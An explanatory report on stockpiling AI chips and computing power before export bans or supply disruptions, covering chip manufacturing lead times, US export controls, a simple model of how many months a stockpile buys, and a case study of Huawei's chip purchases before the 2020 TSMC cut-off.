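# Stockpiling AI chips and computing power before an expected supply disruption

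## AI chips, export controls and the reasons to buy early

Stockpiling AI chips means buying, ordering or renting computing hardware earlier than planned because later supply is in doubt. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, the largest AI projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips, and one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading ones. Buyers could therefore lose supply if a government forbids a sale or if something stops production in Taiwan.

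Some buyers have acted on those risks. Huawei bought heavily before the United States cut it off from TSMC in 2020. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to later US rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes evidence of "significant stockpiling in China" after the first broad controls of 2022. American AI companies, which face no such ban, have signed contracts for computing power years ahead. Whether these purchases and contracts reduce the harm from a later interruption depends first on how long the hardware takes to make and how fast it loses value.

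### From design to data centre

A few companies design AI chips, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Designing one takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The first four generations of Google's chip came out 15 to 27 months apart.

Most chip designers don't own a factory. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. The foundry's machines coat a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across, shine ultraviolet light onto it through a patterned mask, etch away part of the material underneath, and repeat this until layers of circuits cover the wafer. The process has hundreds of steps. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Another plant usually cuts the wafer into dies, the bare pieces of processed silicon.

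AI chips also need fast memory, because a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. The packaging line therefore mounts stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* cites chip analyst Dylan Patel's estimate that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that the die accounts for only 13 to 14% of component costs.

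Memory and packaging are also in the shortest supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced dies. Foundries could in principle have shifted die production from phones to AI chips, but there was hardly any memory or packaging capacity left for the extra chips.

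After packaging, chips go onto circuit boards, the boards go into servers, and the servers go into data centre racks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components estimates that the foundry finishes a wafer about ten weeks before the completed chip ships, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before shipment. A separate Epoch AI calculation puts die production at sixteen weeks before shipment.

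The buyer then has to get the chips running. Futurum Group (2026), an analyst firm, surveyed 824 people who choose data-centre chips. Of those who buy computing hardware, 61.8% reported four months or more between purchasing a cluster and first using it in production, and only 6.2% reported less than two months. Adding the sixteen weeks to the four months gives roughly eight months from silicon to production use, if the maker already has its parts. The wait is longer when parts are short. Nvidia reported lead times of more than 12 months for some of its supplies in its quarterly filing of May 2026.

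Chips that arrive before there is a data centre with electricity to run them sit in a warehouse. Futurum Group's *Is the AI Data Center Gold Rush Unsustainable?* gives 12 to 18 months for building a data centre and three to seven years for getting new power from the grid. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, warns that going from buying land to a finished site can take more than four years.

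A buyer with four months' notice can therefore get little beyond the chips that are already made or in production. That pool can be large. According to figures used by Epoch AI, Nvidia held inventory worth $21.4 billion at cost across all its products in January 2026: $8.8 billion of finished goods, $8.8 billion of partly made goods and $3.8 billion of raw materials.

Because of these lags, the numbers of chips ordered, delivered and in use differ, and press reports often confuse them. Nvidia warns investors that public announcements of planned purchases are "often non-binding and may not result in committed volumes".

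### Stock and flow

The computing stock of a firm, a country or the world is all the AI computing power it has at a given time. Its supply flow is the amount it adds over a given period. Analysts usually measure both in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

A disruption cuts the supply of new chips, but chips already installed keep running. The harm depends on how large the new supply was relative to installed capacity. In AI it has been large, because the capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. Countries also differ widely in how much capacity they already have. Epoch AI's data index *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

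An export ban may not keep out all chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country.

Stockpiling AI chips differs from storing oil against an embargo. Stored oil does nothing until it is burned, which uses it up, but it keeps most of its usefulness in the meantime. A chip can work from the day it is installed and is not used up by working, though it eventually fails. It loses value even when idle, because newer chips do more computation per dollar and per watt. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Individual designs ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years.

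A company that has power and work for its chips therefore has little reason to keep them in storage. A stockpile of finished chips is mostly extra capacity already running, so the buyer benefits even if the disruption never comes. The drawback is that the whole stockpile ages together. Nvidia now aims to release a new generation every year, so a firm that loses access will still be running its last purchase when rivals are two or three generations ahead. The 3.9-year figure may understate how long such a firm would keep using old chips for its most advanced work, since it comes from a period when most developers could replace theirs. During the extra years, the firm would use more electricity for the same work and train models more slowly than it would with newer chips.

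### US controls since 2020

An export control is a government rule that forbids a sale abroad or requires a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American ones. The main steps up to 2025, as CSIS and Nvidia describe them, and the newest one are:

- May 2020: BIS required a licence for chips that foreign foundries make to Huawei's designs with US technology, which closed TSMC to Huawei.
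- October 2022: BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of the tools to make such chips.
- October 2023: BIS tightened the limits to catch the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fit just under the first ones.
- December 2024: BIS in effect banned the sale of advanced HBM to China.
- April 2025: The government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that the earlier rules had allowed.
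- November 2026: BIS required a licence for AI chips bound for data centres, anywhere, that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

These rules vary a good deal in how much formal notice they give. The first Huawei rule allowed 120 days, until 14 September 2020, for goods already in production or shipment, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Commerce Department Targets Huawei with Additional Export Control Restrictions* (2020). Before that period ended, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls in a final rule of 20 August, *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). BIS filed the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026 and it took effect three days later, although data centres already serving the affected customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS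 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Warning time, a broader measure, runs from the first credible sign of a disruption to the day supply stops. Buyers often had longer by that measure, because each rule was a sign that another might follow. Nvidia dates the restriction on the A100 and H100 to August 2022, before the general rule of October. Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden, said of chips redesigned to stay under a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Any Chinese company buying such a chip could take that as a warning.

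Buyers who stockpile chips ahead of a ban take the risk that it never comes or doesn't last. In January 2025 the US government published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, but in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule. Bans can also loosen after they take effect. Nvidia reports that it received licences for some H20 sales from August 2025 and for small amounts of the stronger H200 from February 2026.

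### What a worried buyer can secure

A buyer can take possession of finished chips, collect the parts and tools to make them, or sign a contract for future capacity. How well each option protects the buyer depends on what goes wrong.

| What the buyer holds | Shortage or price rise | Export ban on the buyer | Production halt in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips, installed at home | Protected | Protected | Protected |
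| Memory, dies or chip-making tools | Protected for the items held | Protected if the buyer can make or obtain the rest | Protected only if the remaining steps can happen elsewhere |
| Contract for future chips or rented computing | Largely protected | Exposed, unless the government grants a licence | Exposed for undelivered chips; chips already running elsewhere keep working |

Stockpiling finished chips protects against the widest range of supply disruptions but ties up the most money. An Nvidia H100 cost about $34,000 at release, not including the server. The owner still needs electricity and repairs, and Nvidia warns that export controls can restrict how customers use, repair and resell chips they already have.

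Stockpiling parts makes sense for a firm that can carry out or arrange the remaining manufacturing steps. Before December 2024, US rules covered finished AI chips but mostly did not cover the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside them, and CSIS says Chinese firms were able to buy "massive volumes of HBM" in that period. Huawei could mount that memory beside dies from another source. The scarcest part limits output, so a firm with a thousand dies but only enough memory for three hundred chips can make only three hundred chips. Unlike a stock of parts, a lithography machine can help make new chips for as long as its owner can find spare parts, materials and people to service it.

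Customers can secure a place in the queue by contract. Under a take-or-pay contract, they pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it. Nvidia makes similar commitments to its own suppliers. It has paid premiums and deposits, signed long-term agreements and placed orders it cannot cancel. These measures raised its costs, and it still tells investors that it may fail to secure enough supply.

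A contract gives little protection against a change in the law. The November 2026 rule covers computing power that Chinese companies already rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as stopping buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls. A Chinese company with years left on a lease may therefore lose the computing power if its provider cannot get a licence.

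### Early buying and the delay to AI progress

Economists would call such an early purchase a pull-forward, because the buyer makes it sooner than it would have without the expected disruption. The question is whether expecting a disruption leads buyers to acquire computing power earlier, and whether that reduces the delay to AI progress when the disruption comes. The delay is measured against an AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability.

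It is hard to show that a purchase was a pull-forward when chips are scarce. Leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. In December 2025, a Micron executive called the gap between memory supply and demand the worst in 25 years in the industry. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chip components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, with HBM accounting for about $20 billion of the increase. In such a market, a company has reason to order early to secure supply or avoid the next price rise, even if it isn't thinking about export controls or war. Nvidia also finds that some customers delay purchases when a new generation of chips is close. Better evidence of a pull-forward would be an order placed right after a rule leaked, a quantity well beyond the buyer's earlier plans, or an executive's own explanation.

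Even if one buyer clearly buys chips early, the total number of chips worldwide may not increase. When memory and packaging capacity is almost fully taken, early deliveries to one company delay deliveries to another. The total rises only if suppliers expand in response to the early orders, or if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. A Chinese stockpile could shorten the delay for China while making another buyer wait slightly longer.

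The last step links computing power to progress. According to an Epoch AI analysis cited by IAPS, about 40% of the growth in training computation came from larger numbers of chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from longer training runs. A complete cut-off ends the supply of more and better chips, but the firm can still train for longer on the chips it has, and a larger stockpile gives it more chips to use. How long this can make up for the lost supply depends mainly on how fast the firm's computing power would otherwise have grown.

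## How much time a stockpile buys

A given stockpile replaces fewer months of growth when the buyer's computing power was growing faster. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that new capacity has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates roughly sixfold growth in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first shipped in volume. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but that trend isn't statistically significant, and the data ended before Nvidia had booked any sales of its new Rubin chips.

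These figures describe the flow of new supply, while a stockpile adds to the existing stock. If the flow grows by the same factor each year for several years, the stock ends up growing by nearly that factor too, because recent purchases make up most of it. Other estimates suggest that the two growth rates have been converging. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that total capacity had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, put the growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times for the latest year. A factor of 2.5 a year is a fair round figure for both stock and flow.

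### From a share of the stock to months

Take a buyer with 100 units of computing power whose stock grows 2.5 times a year. It expects to have 250 units in a year's time. If it buys 25 extra units today, it has 125, which it would otherwise have reached about three months from now. For a stock that grows by a factor G each year and a stockpile that enlarges it by a share s, the general formula is:

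**time gained, in years = ln(1 + s) / ln(G)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With s = 0.25 and G = 2.5, the formula gives 0.223 / 0.916 = 0.24 years, or 2.9 months.

A much larger stockpile, equal to the past year's purchases, would put the same buyer only about six months ahead. The buyer had 40 units a year ago and has 100 now, so it bought 60 over the year. Buying another 60 at once would put it 0.470 / 0.916 = 0.51 years ahead. The gain is this small because the buyer was already going to purchase 150 units in the coming year.

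The lead also shrinks if normal purchases continue. A year later, the extra 25 units add only a tenth to a stock of 250, instead of a quarter. The buyer reaches 250 units only 1.4 months sooner than without them.

### When supply falls to a fifth

Suppose a disruption cuts the buyer's supply to 20% of its previous rate and holds it there. The buyer purchased 60 units over the past year, but its purchases rose throughout the year and reached a rate of 100 × ln(2.5) = 91.6 units a year by the last day. The reduced supply is 20% of that final rate, or 18.3 units a year.

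Without a stockpile, the buyer needs 150 more units to reach 250, which takes 150 / 18.3 = 8.2 years. With the extra 25 units it needs 125, which takes 6.8 years. The stockpile saves 25 / 18.3 = 1.36 years, or about 16 months. (Taking 20% of the past year's average instead would leave 12 units a year and raise the saving to 25 months.)

Few restrictions would stay fixed for eight years, though. If the stock starts growing by a factor of 2.5 a year again after two years, the buyer restarts from 136.7 units without the stockpile and from 161.7 with it. That 18% difference puts the buyer ln(1.183) / ln(2.5) = 0.18 years, or 2.2 months, ahead. This calculation assumes that a buyer with a larger stock makes larger purchases. The table also shows the result if later purchases don't depend on the stockpile.

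| Supply from the day of the shock | Years to reach 250 units, no stockpile | With 25 extra units | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 months |
| 20% of the earlier rate, indefinitely | 8.2 | 6.8 | 16 months |
| 20% for two years, then the stock grows 2.5 times a year | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 months |
| 20% for two years, then purchases return to the earlier rate and grow 2.5 times a year | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.6 months |
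| 20% for two years, then purchases grow 2.5 times a year from that low level | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 months |

The answers differ because a stockpile of 25 units saves the time it would take to get another 25, which depends on how fast chips are arriving when the buyer nears its target. Chips arrive at 18.3 units a year during the cut, compared with about 229 units a year after a year of uninterrupted growth. So a stockpile saves the most time when the shortage is deep and still going on when the buyer reaches its target. After supply recovers, the same chips are soon a small part of a much larger stock.

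The deeper the cut in supply, the more time the stockpile saves. If supply falls to half the earlier rate, the 25 units save 6.5 months, and if it falls to a tenth, they save 33. If supply stops completely, the time saved can't be calculated this way, because the buyer stays at 125 units instead of 100 and can't reach 250 until supply returns. A war over Taiwan could bring many buyers close to that situation.

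### Changing the assumptions

The growth rate is the easiest assumption to vary, and reasonable people could choose quite different values. Li's figure of 4.6 times applies to agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) and accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as raw arithmetic. The computing power of a buyer under government restrictions may have been growing much more slowly than the world's.

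| Yearly growth before the shock | 25% stockpile, on the day it arrives | Same stockpile, supply stuck at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6.6 months | 37 months |
| 2 times | 3.9 months | 22 months |
| 2.5 times | 2.9 months | 16 months |
| 3.3 times | 2.2 months | 13 months |
| 4.6 times | 1.8 months | 10 months |

The same stockpile therefore gives a slow-growing buyer more time than it gives a fast-growing one. But the slow-growing buyer also has less computing power coming, so the extra time doesn't make it better off.

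Chip failures weaken the long-shortage result more. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. If a fifth of the chips fail or retire each year, a buyer with 100 units loses 20 in the first year and receives only 18.3. Its stock slowly shrinks and never reaches 250, with or without the stockpile. At a supply of 18.3 units a year, the buyer could reach 250 only if chips lasted more than 13 years on average. The extra 25 units still keep the buyer above its original 100 for nearly seven years.

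A steady loss of one fifth probably overstates early failures, since 60% of the stock is less than a year old when the shock comes. Even so, in the two-year interruption it only reduces the saving from 2.2 to about 2.1 months.

If the buyer has enough electricity for only half the stockpile, the immediate gain drops from 2.9 months to 1.5. If it connects the remaining chips a year later, it loses a year's work from them but still reaches 250 units 16 months early in the long shortage, because that target was years away. Buying chips before the data centre is ready can therefore be reasonable, as long as the power arrives well before the shortage ends and before the chips become too old to be worth running.

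### How much computing power there is

Converting a share into a number of chips requires the size of the total stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average power consumption, before server and data centre overheads.

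ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a later world total of 20 million and estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chips made by Chinese companies account for about 0.9 million, legally imported chips for 0.46 million and smuggled chips for 0.45 million. Chinese companies rent the remaining million or so in other countries. A separate estimate, based on the computing power that China's AI models need, is also roughly 2.8 million.

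The million rented H100-equivalents are the least certain part of ChinaTalk's estimate. Without them, China has about 1.8 million on its own territory, or 9% of the world total, close to the 10% that Epoch AI derived from customs records. ChinaTalk also did not subtract burned-out chips, so the working stock is smaller than its estimate.

The 72% share that Epoch AI gives the United States would come to roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, about seven times China's share. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one. According to Epoch AI, the chip designer Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. That is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of the combined computing power of all AI chips in China.

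A 25% stockpile for China would therefore be about 0.7 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone would need nearly half a gigawatt at the average power draw in Epoch AI's count.

H100-equivalents are an imperfect unit for this purpose because they compare peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H20 scores low on that measure, but ChinaTalk points out that its memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at serving users. A stockpile of such chips could be worth more for running models than the formula suggests, and less for training them.

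### One buyer's gain and the world's

Suppose Chinese buyers obtained that extra 0.7 million H100-equivalents by outbidding others while the factories were at full capacity, so the world's total supply stayed the same. China's position would improve by 2.9 months. Everyone else would have 16.5 million H100-equivalents instead of 17.2 million, a 4% reduction that would put them about 17 days behind their trend.

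A small buyer can add a lot to its stock by taking chips that would have gone to others, without leaving any of them much worse off, but a very large buyer can't. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. To enlarge their stock by a quarter this way, they would have to take chips equal to 61% of everything the rest of the world owned. If the largest companies want to stockpile, they mostly have to get factories to make more chips.

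With so little spare capacity, raising output mostly means building new plants. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A stockpiler that keeps its chips in a warehouse also leaves less computing power in use than if someone else had bought them.

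Fear of a shortage can also make the shortage worse. Klumpp and Su (2024), in *Stockpiling and Shortages*, modelled the toilet-paper shortages of the COVID-19 pandemic. When supply falls short and prices can't rise enough to bring demand back in line, people who expect empty shelves buy extra, which empties the shelves and gives others a reason to do the same. The same initial shortfall can lead to different amounts of hoarding, depending on what buyers expect of each other. Chip prices are more flexible than supermarket prices, but to the extent that suppliers ration chips, buyers could hoard them in the same way.

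Stockpiles can affect prices as well as quantities. After the OPEC oil embargo, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1977), in *Stockpiling strategies and cartel prices*, studied a government that buys a commodity from a cartel and later releases it to its own consumers. In the second of two periods, the cartel has to charge less because its customers already have part of what they need. In the simplest case, with no storage costs and no discounting of the future, the price is 6% above the ordinary monopoly level in the first period and 29% below it in the second. The government loses money by buying at the high price and selling at the low one, but its citizens gain more from the lower second-period price than the government loses.

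No private firm would stockpile at a loss, because it would bear the whole loss and receive only a small part of the benefit. Nichols and Zeckhauser therefore argue for a government role. They note that private stockpiles will also be too small when stockpiling makes an embargo less likely. In their models, the seller always gains because it makes extra sales early.

Their result applies only partly to AI chips. They assume a producer that can supply any quantity at the price it sets, which Nvidia can't do while memory and packaging are short. They also assume a seller that cares only about profit, whereas governments impose export controls for security reasons. The seller's early gain does apply, since a chip maker facing an export ban benefits if foreign customers stock up first.

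### If no disruption comes

If a buyer purchases 25 extra units and supply then continues, it already owns what it had planned to buy over the next 2.9 months. It can stop ordering for that long, or halve its orders for about five months, and then return to its original buying plan. Its supplier sees a surge in orders followed by a slump, even though supply was never disrupted and the total sold is unchanged. A buyer that wanted more chips anyway may keep the extra units and continue ordering.

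Economists have measured such a swing in ordinary goods. During the 1990s, the US Congress voted each summer on whether Chinese imports would keep their low tariffs. Losing them would have raised rates about tenfold on average, but this never happened. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2019) uses monthly trade data for 1,812 categories of goods. To remove ordinary seasonal patterns such as Christmas toy sales, it compares American imports from China with American imports from elsewhere, European imports from China, and the years after the low tariffs became permanent.

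For a product with the median tariff risk, imports rose about 8% above their reference level before the vote and later fell about 8% below it. The swing was larger for goods that are easier to store. In the economists' model, importers behaved as if the tariffs had only a 3.2% chance of rising each year. The cost of holding extra stock in case of a 30% tariff lowered their annual profits by 3 to 7%, with larger effects on smaller firms.

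Even a small chance of a trade barrier can lead importers to buy earlier. An export ban should produce a stronger response than a tariff, because the buyer can't get around it by paying more. But importers in the model began to buy more only two or three months before the decision, which would be too late for most AI chips that aren't already in production. The model also predicts less stockpiling of goods that lose value quickly, as chips do.

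Buyers react much more when the change is certain. Khan and Khederlarian (2018), in *How Does Trade Respond to Anticipated Tariff Changes?*, examined the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which cut tariffs on a published schedule. Importers expecting a lower tariff had a reason to wait, so they ran down their stocks and bought later. For each percentage point of an upcoming cut, American imports from Mexico fell 6% in November and December, then rose 12% in the first months after the cut. Alessandria and colleagues compared the two episodes and found that the response per point of tariff was several times larger under NAFTA.

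The NAFTA study is also a reason to interpret chip shipments around a ban carefully. Buyers had shifted purchases across the date of a tariff cut, so imports overstated the cut's short-run effect on what Americans actually used by 68%, or by 56% in Khan and Khederlarian's 2021 version. Similarly, a steep fall in chip deliveries after a ban exaggerates the immediate loss of computing power if the buyer filled its data centres beforehand. A buyer that expects a ban to be lifted soon may also hold back orders it could place today.

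### Reaching a capability before the shock

A stockpile can shorten the delay a disruption causes. A buyer that uses the chips as they arrive may also reach a goal before the disruption begins.

Suppose the buyer will have 100 ordinary units on the day of the shock and some AI capability requires 110. Without early buying, it adds the last 10 units at 18.3 a year and reaches 110 units 6.5 months after the shock. With 25 extra units already running, it needs only 85 ordinary ones, which it has about two months before the shock. Buying early therefore gains it nearly nine months, and it keeps the finished model even if chips are scarce later.

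If the shock never comes, the capability still arrives about 3.4 months earlier than if nobody had worried about one. An expected disruption can therefore speed up AI development for a while. Whether it does so worldwide depends on who gets the chips. When chip factories are at full capacity, moving chips to the leading developer could bring forward the first system with a given capability, but moving them to a developer far behind would more likely delay it.

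### From computing power to progress

These results are in months of computing growth, which differ from months of AI progress because researchers also find algorithms that get more out of the same chips. Suppose algorithms make each unit of computing power three times as productive every year. Without a shock, the buyer's effective computing power then grows by a factor of 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 in a year.

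With supply stuck at 20%, effective computing power after t years is (1 + 0.183t) × 3^t times its level on the day of the shock. It reaches 7.5 times that level after 1.6 years, whereas chips alone take 8.2 years to grow 2.5 times. With the stockpile, the 1 in the formula becomes 1.25, and effective computing power reaches 7.5 after about 1.45 years. Measured this way, the delay caused by the shock falls to about seven months, of which the stockpile removes less than two.

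That is too optimistic about algorithmic progress, because researchers test new ideas on the same scarce chips. If algorithmic improvement slows to 1.5 times a year, the buyer needs 3.7 years without the stockpile and 3.4 with it, a saving of a little over three months. So the saving depends heavily on how much a chip shortage would slow research.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published relevant estimates from its model of how AI research speeds up as AI systems take over more of it. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calculated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three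 days, though the group thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

The six-week pause causes a delay of only a few days because it stops one training run and little else. Anthropic's researchers keep their chips, experiments and current models, but lose the extra help that a better model would have given them during those six weeks. The ratio of delay to pause, about 6%, does not apply to a loss of chips, which takes computing power away from experiments as well as training.

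Other interruptions in the same model cause much longer delays. Lifland estimates that if companies always waited 60 to 90 days before using a new AI model for AI research, they would fully automate that research about two months later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the model for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and got a delay of about four months. The delays add up because companies would wait again with every new AI model, although research would continue in the meantime with one that is only slightly worse.

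The closest comparison to a chip shortage is a limit on research computing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies use at most 15% of their computing power to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving AI) by a year. The company in their example uses 64% of its computing power for this work, so the cap would cut that share by about 77%.

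When a buyer's supply falls to 20%, its stock takes about 23 months to fall 77% below the level planned for that date, and the 25% stockpile extends this to between 25 and 26 months. The buyer can also protect its research for longer by moving chips away from customers, which a company under the proposed cap may not do.

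## Huawei's chip purchases before the 2020 cut-off

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, had sixteen months to buy chips between the US blacklisting that first put its supply in doubt and the day TSMC stopped delivering to it. Most of the chips it bought in that time went into phones and mobile-network equipment rather than AI servers. But enough time has passed to see how the stocks ran down and how long Huawei took to find a replacement for its phone processors.

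### Sixteen months of warning

On 16 May 2019 BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, and in August it added 46 more. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company anything that US export rules cover. The listing restricted Huawei's purchases of American chips and software, but Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the company's most important chips, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. A senior Commerce Department official later said Huawei had got around the listing mainly by using foreign chip factories, Export Compliance Daily reported.

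US officials spent several months considering how to close that gap, according to Mayer Brown's *Huawei's Supply Chain Faces New Challenges* (2020). On 15 May 2020, BIS closed it by extending the foreign-produced direct product rule, which covers some goods made abroad with American technology, to chips designed by Huawei. Huawei was then TSMC's second-largest customer, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020).

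The 120-day grace period covered only goods whose production had started before 15 May, according to a legal alert on JD Supra. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders on the day of the rule and planned to ship no wafers after 14 September, as AnandTech's *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments in September* reported. During those four months, Huawei could receive TSMC chips but not order more. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips take sixteen weeks from die production to shipment, almost the whole grace period, so a wafer started just before the rule would barely have made the deadline. Huawei's main opportunity to order from TSMC was therefore the year between the blacklisting and the new rule.

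On 17 August, four weeks before the deadline, BIS extended the controls to off-the-shelf chips designed by other companies, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule*. Until then, Huawei could still hope to replace its own phone processors with another firm's. It had much less warning before losing that option than before losing its own processors.

### The build-up in Huawei's accounts

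Huawei's annual reports show the value of the parts it held, but not the number of chips. The table gives year-end values in billions of yuan, except for the last column, which gives the cost of the goods Huawei sold during the year.

| Year | Raw materials | All inventories | Advance payments to suppliers | Cost of goods sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 35.4 | 94.5 | 2.9 | 375.6 |
| 2019 | 58.5 | 165.4 | 2.9 | 456.6 |
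| 2020 | 89.2 | 167.3 | 8.8 | 460.0 |
| 2021 | 91.6 | 161.1 | 25.4 | 250.9 |
| 2022 | 87.7 | 162.9 | 47.4 | 271.4 |
| 2023 | 73.4 | 154.3 | 52.0 | 282.7 |

Huawei's raw-material inventory rose 65% in 2019, while revenue rose 19%, according to its *Annual Report 2019*. The inventory rose another 52% in 2020, while revenue grew by less than 4%, according to its *Annual Report 2020*. If the inventory had grown only as fast as the cost of goods sold since 2018, it would have reached about 43 billion yuan by the end of 2020. It was 46 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion) higher than that, and this excess is a crude estimate of the stockpile. The estimate includes parts of every kind, and some of it may reflect higher prices or caution during the pandemic. Still, the inventory grew so much faster than sales that it is good evidence Huawei bought parts early. More than two-fifths of the two-year increase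 came in 2019, before the foundry rule was introduced.

Huawei stockpiled for a second year in 2020, increasing its raw materials by 31 billion yuan. Its total inventories barely changed because its stocks of finished and dispatched goods shrank by 26 billion yuan.

These purchases strained Huawei's cash. Cash flow from operations fell 61.5% in 2020 to 35.2 billion yuan, or $5.4 billion, which Fortune (2021) blamed on the rush to buy chips. Huawei gave other reasons, including research, cloud investment and a drop in what it owed suppliers. That drop overlaps with Fortune's explanation. Trade payables fell by 61 billion yuan, as one would expect if Huawei paid for large deliveries made before September and then received far fewer new bills. Cha's *Event on the 31st* reported that Ken Hu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in March 2021 that the company had used a lot of cash to stockpile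 chips.

Some of the money was wasted. Huawei wrote down its inventories by 11.3 billion yuan in 2020, about a quarter of the estimated stockpile, after writing down 3.8 billion yuan in 2019. It explained that the US rules might leave some raw materials and half-finished goods unusable. Parts such as screens and cameras are of little use to a phone maker that has run out of processors.

### How long each stock was meant to last

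The best-documented purchase is of the Tiangang, a communications chip for 5G base stations. According to a Bloomberg article that TechCentral carried in October 2020, TSMC began raising output in late 2019 and shipped more than two million units before the cut-off. The orders were so large that TSMC executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand. Huawei told Chinese mobile operators that its stock of components would support construction in 2021 and beyond.

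Huawei was installing base stations throughout the period when the two million chips were delivered, so its stock in September 2020 was smaller. Chinese operators had built 690,000 5G base stations in about a year, and Huawei was winning more than half of the orders. At half of that total, or 345,000 stations a year, two million chips would last roughly six years if each station used one chip, or a little under two years if each station had three antenna units with one chip apiece.

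The supply of phone processors was much tighter. In September 2020 a telecoms expert estimated that Huawei had about 10 million Kirin 9000 processors, enough for half a year, according to a note by Counterpoint Research. Peter Richardson, a Counterpoint analyst, said this assumed Huawei had every other part it needed for its new Mate 40 phone. Fortune (2020) reported that Counterpoint expected Huawei's chip stockpile to run out, possibly by March or April 2021. Huawei shipped 240 million phones in 2019, according to Richard Yu, the head of its consumer business (Fortune, 2020). Ten million processors would be enough for about 4% of that number, although the 10 million estimate left out older and cheaper processors.

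TSMC also made the main die of Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chip from 2019 until September 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. It is hard to tell how long Huawei's stock of these dies lasted, partly because the company later obtained more TSMC dies through intermediaries and stockpiled foreign memory to go with them.

### After deliveries stopped

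Huawei's consumer business, which sells phones, tablets, laptops and watches, still grew by 3.3% in 2020. Huawei's total revenue fell 28.6% in 2021, mainly because consumer sales dropped, according to its *2021 Annual Report*. Ratopati's *Huawei Releases 2022 Global Annual Report* lists consumer revenue of 214.5 billion yuan for 2022, which is 56% below the 2020 level.

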